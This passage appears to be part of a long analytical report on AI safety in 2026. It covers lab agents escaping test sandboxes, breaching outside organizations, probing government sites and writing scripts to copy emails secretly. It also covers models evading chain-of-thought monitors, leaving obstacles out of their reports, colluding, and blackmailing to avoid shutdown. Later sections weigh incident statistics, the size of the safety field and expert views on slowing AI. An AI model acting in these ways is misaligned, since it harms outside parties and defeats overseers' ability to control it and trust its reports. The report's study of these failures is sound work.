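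Twenty-three days after the big training run restarted, on September 20, another research model got onto the internet. It exploited a configuration error and gained only limited access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The route was new, but OpenAI had spent the summer trying to prevent this kind of failure.

OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came on September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found keys to Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission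 and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI later described an 11-day pause ending on October 1, which would mean it began on September 20. Both dates could be right if the company stopped one training run first and the others later.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It announced this on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, adding that it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

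Outside reviewers were less able to confirm that the repairs had worked. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

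OpenAI also shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also concludes that sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) is not enough alone, and that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same announcement, describes a new control that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds.

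OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Its system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. If those results are accurate, the delay may have kept a less obedient model from the public until OpenAI had one that behaved as well as GPT-6 Astra. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. The blogger argues that test scores become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

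### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found similar cases. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). It disclosed a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that all four incidents happened during security tests that people had mistakenly connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after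 trying and failing to abort.

A wrongly connected test is easier to correct than an agent that defeats the controls around it. But these cases also took a long time to become public. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so if the test of the early version came before the release, the public didn't hear about it for more than six months. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

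Ordinary users have run into milder problems. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* relays a Reuters review of more than 24 internal posts at Meta about unprompted actions by its assistant, Muse. In one case, Muse read an employee's private message in the app Signal. Meta calls the cases isolated. Signal responded by blocking screenshots, but its president acknowledged that agents could still get at messages in other ways.

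A fix can also cause a new failure. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that training the model to resist prompt injections caused the behaviour. By Crawford's test, the new problem may still be better than the old one, since the scripts did no harm and Astra resists prompt injections much better than its predecessor.

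### What the counts measure

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, counts 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. That doesn't establish that AI became less safe. The number of documented incidents, N, depends on three things:

N = U × p × r

The number of documented AI incidents depends on how often people use AI, the probability that a use leads to an incident, and the share of incidents that somebody documents. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the documented share stayed the same, incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only 20%, with the same documented share, incidents per use rose by about 29%. If use didn't change but journalists and researchers documented twice the share of incidents, incidents per use again fell by about 22%.

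The number of known incidents also depends heavily on who looks for them. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the new internal process for reporting such problems. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

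Definitions of an incident also differ. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7. That rate would produce about 4,100 incidents a year, or 11 times the AI Index total for 2025, even though the AI Index covers many other kinds of harm.

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during security evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute counted 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, according to Hindustan Times. Even within one set of tests, these counts don't show which model is more likely to misbehave unless we also know how many times the institute ran each one.

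Detailed cases are better evidence about how failures happen than about how often they happen. A doctor who describes ten patients with the same unusual side effect gives good reason to suspect the drug, but can't tell how common the effect is without knowing how many people took it. Similarly, OpenAI's account establishes that agents can cooperate to attack another company without anyone asking them to, and that the fixes made in early July were inadequate. It can't establish how often such attacks happen.

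The published cases are also a biased sample. They leave out failures that nobody has noticed, so the true detection delays could be much longer than 12 days. They also leave out attacks that a repair prevented, which makes the repairs look less successful than they were. According to The Decoder, METR wants to get better evidence by having companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

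### How well the cycle worked

Much of what happened in 2026 fits the argument that developers will learn from small failures. Hugging Face contained the attack, and its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. No one was reported hurt. OpenAI published a detailed explanation within six weeks and changed how it trains and monitors its models, accepting delays and the use of more computing power. It also seems to have become much faster at responding. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents with the July attack but apparently stopped the September run on the day of the failure.

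The last stage of the cycle, in which the failure does not return, has the least support. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission on at least three occasions, around May 26, July 8 and September 20, or about once every 59 days. If escapes continued at random at that rate, there would be a 38% chance of none in the eight weeks after training resumed on October 1. The chance of seeing none would fall below 5% only after nearly six months. By then, OpenAI would probably be training a more capable model than the one that produced the good record.

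Much also depended on OpenAI's own decisions. It resumed the hacking tests two days after discovering the July break-in, and in September it decided when to stop and when its repairs were good enough to restart. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable.

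Such decisions put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. It still paused training twice, which is evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always prevail, but one pause lasted only two weeks and the other 11 days. A less cautious company might not have paused at all. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, but President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

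Outside pressure has grown since then. About a dozen states are suing OpenAI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation. The company has also agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo, deep access to its models and systems, which ITPro links to political pressure and a White House accord that OpenAI signed. The evaluators could help with the problem METR and Redwood had in October, when they had to rely on the company's own account of its repairs, but they cannot stop a training run.

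OpenAI could explain the July attack largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing in their chains of thought. They were highly explicit about trying to deceive the scoring program, and made little attempt to fool human reviewers. OpenAI then searched the reasoning from millions of earlier runs to find out how the behaviour had developed. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. If later models keep improving at this, the next attack may be much harder to explain, and developers may not know what to fix.

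## How much work has been done, and whether experts expect it to suffice

Few people work full time on preventing failures like those of 2026. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, he estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in the other fields. For comparison, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about preparing to slow AI down.

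### The size of the field

McAleese searched for organizations that work on AI safety and used their websites to estimate how many of their staff did this work. This method misses people who study safety elsewhere, such as a university researcher who spends half the week on it. People in the field reported errors in both directions. One said a research centre listed with 10 technical staff had about 18. Another thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed at his own centre worked on the governance of very powerful AI. McAleese's fitted curve shows the number of technical staff growing by 21% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little under four years.

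Counts of publications depend even more on definitions. A commenter on McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, cites a study that found fewer than 20 new alignment preprints and forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts, which aren't peer reviewed, grew much faster than preprints. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used a broader definition of safety research and estimated that it made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022.

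AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so any total is a guess. If each of McAleese's 1,100 workers cost $1 million a year in pay, overheads and computing power, the whole field would cost $1.1 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies for a living, lists $500 billion in computing deals by Anthropic alone. The safety field would take about 450 years to spend that much. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because such deals usually run for years and some of the computing power goes to safety work, such as monitoring AI agents.

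Headcount is a poor measure of progress because it records effort rather than results. A hundred people could spend ten years on a method that fails on the next generation of models. Headcount also doesn't capture productivity gains from AI tools. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, describes an informal poll of alignment managers. They would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools do as much as 100 without them, each person is a third more productive.

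Some researchers don't want the field to grow. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, supports a pause in AI development. He told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about extinction than about a few companies controlling extremely powerful AI, and better alignment could strengthen that control.

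### Estimating the whole task

Whether the effort is enough also depends on how much work the problem requires. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to estimate this using a difficulty scale that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted online in 2023. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with steam engines, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP in between, in order of difficulty. P versus NP is an unsolved question in mathematics about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

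The post's author, who has followed the field since 2009, asked language models to estimate how many person-years of work each task had taken.

| Task | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | 1971 to now, unsolved | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety | 2001 to now, unsolved | 3,600–27,000 |

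These figures are very rough. Boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of the steam total, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. The note beside that entry lists 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years if that many had worked throughout. The rocketry figure includes all the engineering work, while the steam figure includes only safety work.

The language models' estimates for AI safety also differed. Most fell between 3,500 and 12,600 person-years, but ChatGPT twice gave much higher ranges, one of them reaching 26,000. The author found no clear reason for this, and even considered whether one of the models was deliberately doing poor work on a question about AI safety. He combined the lowest and highest figures and added a little for research into how language models learn.

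McAleese's count supports the lower part of this range. If 1,100 people work on AI safety this year and the field has always grown by 21% a year, the total so far is about 6,300 person-years. A broader definition of who works on AI safety would raise the total.

The author then compared what each field had achieved after a similar amount of work. Steam engineers had put in about 3,600 person-years by around 1870, when they had good safety valves and the main laws of thermodynamics but still had more than three quarters of the work to do. Rocket engineers reached 27,000 person-years around 1954, when they could send a missile 200 miles but had done less than 1% of the work for the moon landing by this measure. He thinks AI safety is less far along than steam safety was at that point, but further along than rocketry was. He guesses that 10% of the work is done, or perhaps 20% excluding the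 most routine parts.

He based that guess on his judgment of the field, not on a calculation. If he is right, the whole task would take 18,000 to 270,000 person-years, depending on the estimate used for the work so far. Even the highest figure is less than a tenth of the work that went into Apollo.

He has some evidence of progress. Language models already understand human values well, so programmers don't have to write those values down by hand, as researchers once feared they would. The remaining danger, he writes, is a system that understands what people want and doesn't care. Repairs can also be quick. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it malicious in general. By June, several teams had explained the cause and shown how to reverse it. This took four months, less time than any fix in the historical cases, but researchers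 had produced the failure in a laboratory, and no attacker was trying to bring it back.

### How long the rest would take

If a field has long grown at a rate g a year, the total work it has done also grows at about that rate. So if a share f of the task is complete, the number of years left is:

T = ln(1/f) / ln(1 + g)

At 20% growth, with 10% of the work done, this gives 12.6 years. The table shows how the answer changes with the share done and the growth rate. The first and last rows show the results if AI safety takes as much work as steam safety or Apollo did, and if people have done 10,000 person-years so far. The last column shows the results if growth jumps from 20% to 50% now.

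| Share done now | Years left at 20% growth | Years left at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (as large as steam safety) | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.3% (as large as Apollo) | 32 | 16 |

The author hopes for at least five years before AI matches people at most intellectual work. At 20% growth, the share of the work done by then would rise from 10% to about 25%, or from 20% to about 50%. At 50% growth, it would reach about 40% or 80%. He therefore expects the work to be late, and wants the field to grow more than twice as fast and to gain more time. He thinks money limits growth more than talent does, since applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later.

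If the deadline is three years away, the shares at 20% growth would be about 17% and 35%. Halving the share already done delays the finish by 3.8 years. An optimist and a pessimist whose estimates of the difficulty differ by a factor of two, a modest gap given how rough the figures are, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the work will be finished in time.

The calculation also treats person-years as interchangeable, but some research has to wait for earlier results, so doubling the staff may not halve the time. If alignment is more like P versus NP, it needs an idea nobody has had, and most of the work so far may contribute nothing. The author doubts that alignment is like this, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another. He also argues that a very intelligent system could accept a simple motive that it fully understands, as he accepts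 his own attachment to his family despite knowing the brain chemistry behind it. He concedes that the gap between this personal experience and a tested method is dangerous.

AI labour could shorten all these times. The author thinks that trustworthy AI systems could supply millions of person-years of work within a few years, but that people would still have to plan and check it.

### What surveys have asked

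In October 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey so far to ask AI researchers about alignment. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or journals, and the response rate was about 15%. Some of them read computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of how a capable system could pursue the goal it was given and ruin something people had forgotten to mention. Of these, about 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than the others.

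AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with its priority at the time. It defined this as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks instead of improving capabilities. About 70% of respondents wanted it to have higher priority. That supports the view that the effort was too small, though people often want more research on any subject a survey mentions.

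Respondents were also asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. The researchers answered before AI agents could do much unsupervised work and three years before the attack on Hugging Face, so their views may have changed.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks studying why people disagree about AI risk, working with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after reading and debating the other's arguments. They disagreed far less about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of extinction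 or other severe harm in that period at around 30%, and the worried group put it at around 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which solutionists and their critics also dispute.

Neither survey included a question on whether alignment methods would be ready before the systems that need them. A forecaster who gives extinction a low probability may expect a quick solution, slow progress in capabilities or a slowdown imposed by governments.

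### Reasons to expect success

Leike has come closest to answering that question with a yes. His evidence comes from an automated audit that Anthropic uses, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Early in 2025, he was so nervous about models that lied and cheated that he wrote an internal memo about them. By November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was much better aligned than the company's models from May, and the latest models from OpenAI and Google had improved too. Simple measures worked well. After Anthropic added a few sets of training data, behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown fell to nearly zero and stayed there.

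Leike says alignment is solvable but nobody has solved it. People can still read and understand what today's models produce, but once they can't, he expects that many current methods will no longer work as they do now. He spent much of 2025 working on how to teach models to do hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and reports little progress. His plan relies on automated alignment research, which he thinks could begin before those methods fail.

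He wrote this in January 2026. That spring, Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems during tests that the company had mistakenly connected to the internet. Because of that mistake, the breaches don't show that the audit scores were wrong, but a good score was evidently not enough to prevent harm. In July, Leike signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a more conditional case for optimism. He puts existential risk from misaligned AI at 7% if governments are willing to coordinate and invest heavily in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people work to reduce it. This is close to the conditional version of solutionism, but the effort must include international politics.

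Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks there is plenty of time. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that people first needed a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike's concern to asking in 1925 how to control airliners that cross oceans at almost the speed of sound. He thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build guardrails into the different kind of system that will.

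The comparison with aircraft holds only if dangerous AI is decades away and engineers will learn from crashes in the meantime. But a system can be dangerous without having every ability an animal has. LeCun may be right that language models lack a cat's grasp of the physical world, but OpenAI's agents did not need that grasp to break into another company's servers.

### Progress that falls short

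Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he plots his intuitions rather than data. He says the best news is that developers have kept improving alignment even though people can no longer supervise everything models do. Developers can do this, he says, because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so one model can monitor another. If that changed, he warns, developers would struggle even to measure alignment.

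Four months later, OpenAI's agents colluded in the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to weaken Barak's observation about collusion. They made little effort to hide the collusion from people, so his observation about scheming may still hold.

Barak rates society's readiness for AI lowest. He sees no sign that governments are preparing for its effects on biological and cyber security, jobs or democracy. In his view, people could suffer serious harm even if engineers solved alignment.

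Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, is similarly pleased with current models and worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he calls most of today's language models "pretty well aligned" and thinks it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

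Hubinger and Leike work for the same company and can see the same data. They seem to agree that today's models are fairly well aligned, and differ mainly in how far they expect that success to carry over to systems that people can't understand.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when the field had about 300 technical researchers, expressed optimism that ordinary machine learning research could solve alignment but called the effort far too small. The number of researchers has since doubled, but Barak and Hubinger still think the work is behind.

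### Calls to slow down

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models with human feedback, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that there is a high risk of AI taking control from people within three years. He thinks the odds would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that any number is somebody's opinion, and that no model or set of past cases supports a precise figure.

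Christiano's main reason is that training rewards models for high scores, and they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial". He expects human feedback, the method he helped create, to break down at some point. The research centre he runs is working on a theoretical alternative, and he puts the alternative's chance of success nearer 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

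Christiano also expects capability growth to speed up. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he says that AI systems made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if the same happened in AI research, which he considers messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power.

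Christiano wants the slowdown to start now because a later one would be harder. In the interview covered by *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he says that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety, someone might well steal or leak it. The company might also fail to notice a problem. Developers therefore need better security and better ways of assessing risk before they can safely stop at the most dangerous point.

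Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking international cooperation. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) connects the surge in public concern that month to Coxon's resignation and to calls like Amodei's.

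The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing alone, so the tools for a joint slowdown have to exist before anyone needs them. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development".

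Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop, because they think nobody has even the outline of a method that would work on the first critical attempt. The organization they lead once hoped for a mathematical solution and now puts more of its effort into persuading people to pause. Unlike Yampolskiy, they don't claim that control is impossible. But the claim that alignment is possible in principle has had little scrutiny. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* that researchers usually assert it in a single sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy.

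### What a slowdown would cost

Barak doesn't think a pause is feasible and isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but warned that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and could make things worse if implemented badly. Christiano accepts that people who hold back from using AI face their own risks while others keep using it.

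The growth calculation gives a rough idea of how much a pause could help. With 10% of the work done now and 20% growth, the field would be 25% done after five years. If everyone then paused capabilities research for two years, safety researchers would bring the total to about 36%. Raising the field's growth to 50% from the start would bring it to about 43% without any pause. But a pause would help much more if companies moved their capabilities researchers to safety while it lasted, and very little if they waited for it to end.

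A pause might hurt users less than it sounds. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using the ones they have. She reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. A company that stops alone stands to lose more, because its rivals can win its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety rules since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

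### Interests and selection

Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of advanced AI has a stake in the answer. Leike, Hubinger and Amodei work for Anthropic, which earns more if customers trust its models and has filed to sell shares to the public. Critics suspect that the company supports regulation that would suit it, and Mowshowitz describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Amodei replies that Anthropic has made costly decisions for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. He adds that a company has far more influence on the industry's standards if it is at the frontier, an argument that gives a safety-minded company a reason to keep racing.

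People who warn about AI also have financial interests. Christiano's centre and many of the organizations McAleese counted depend on funders who believe the problem is serious and unsolved. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models are a dead end.

Selection also affects what each group believes. The LessWrong author points out that people who think the risk is very high may refuse to work at an AI company, while those who think it is low may choose a company less focused on safety than Anthropic. Resignations and firings change the mix further, and a poll of current staff would miss the people who left. David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's system card, left OpenAI in October 2026 because he thought AI companies weren't nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* says he isn't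 very worried about existential risk. OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers around the same time.
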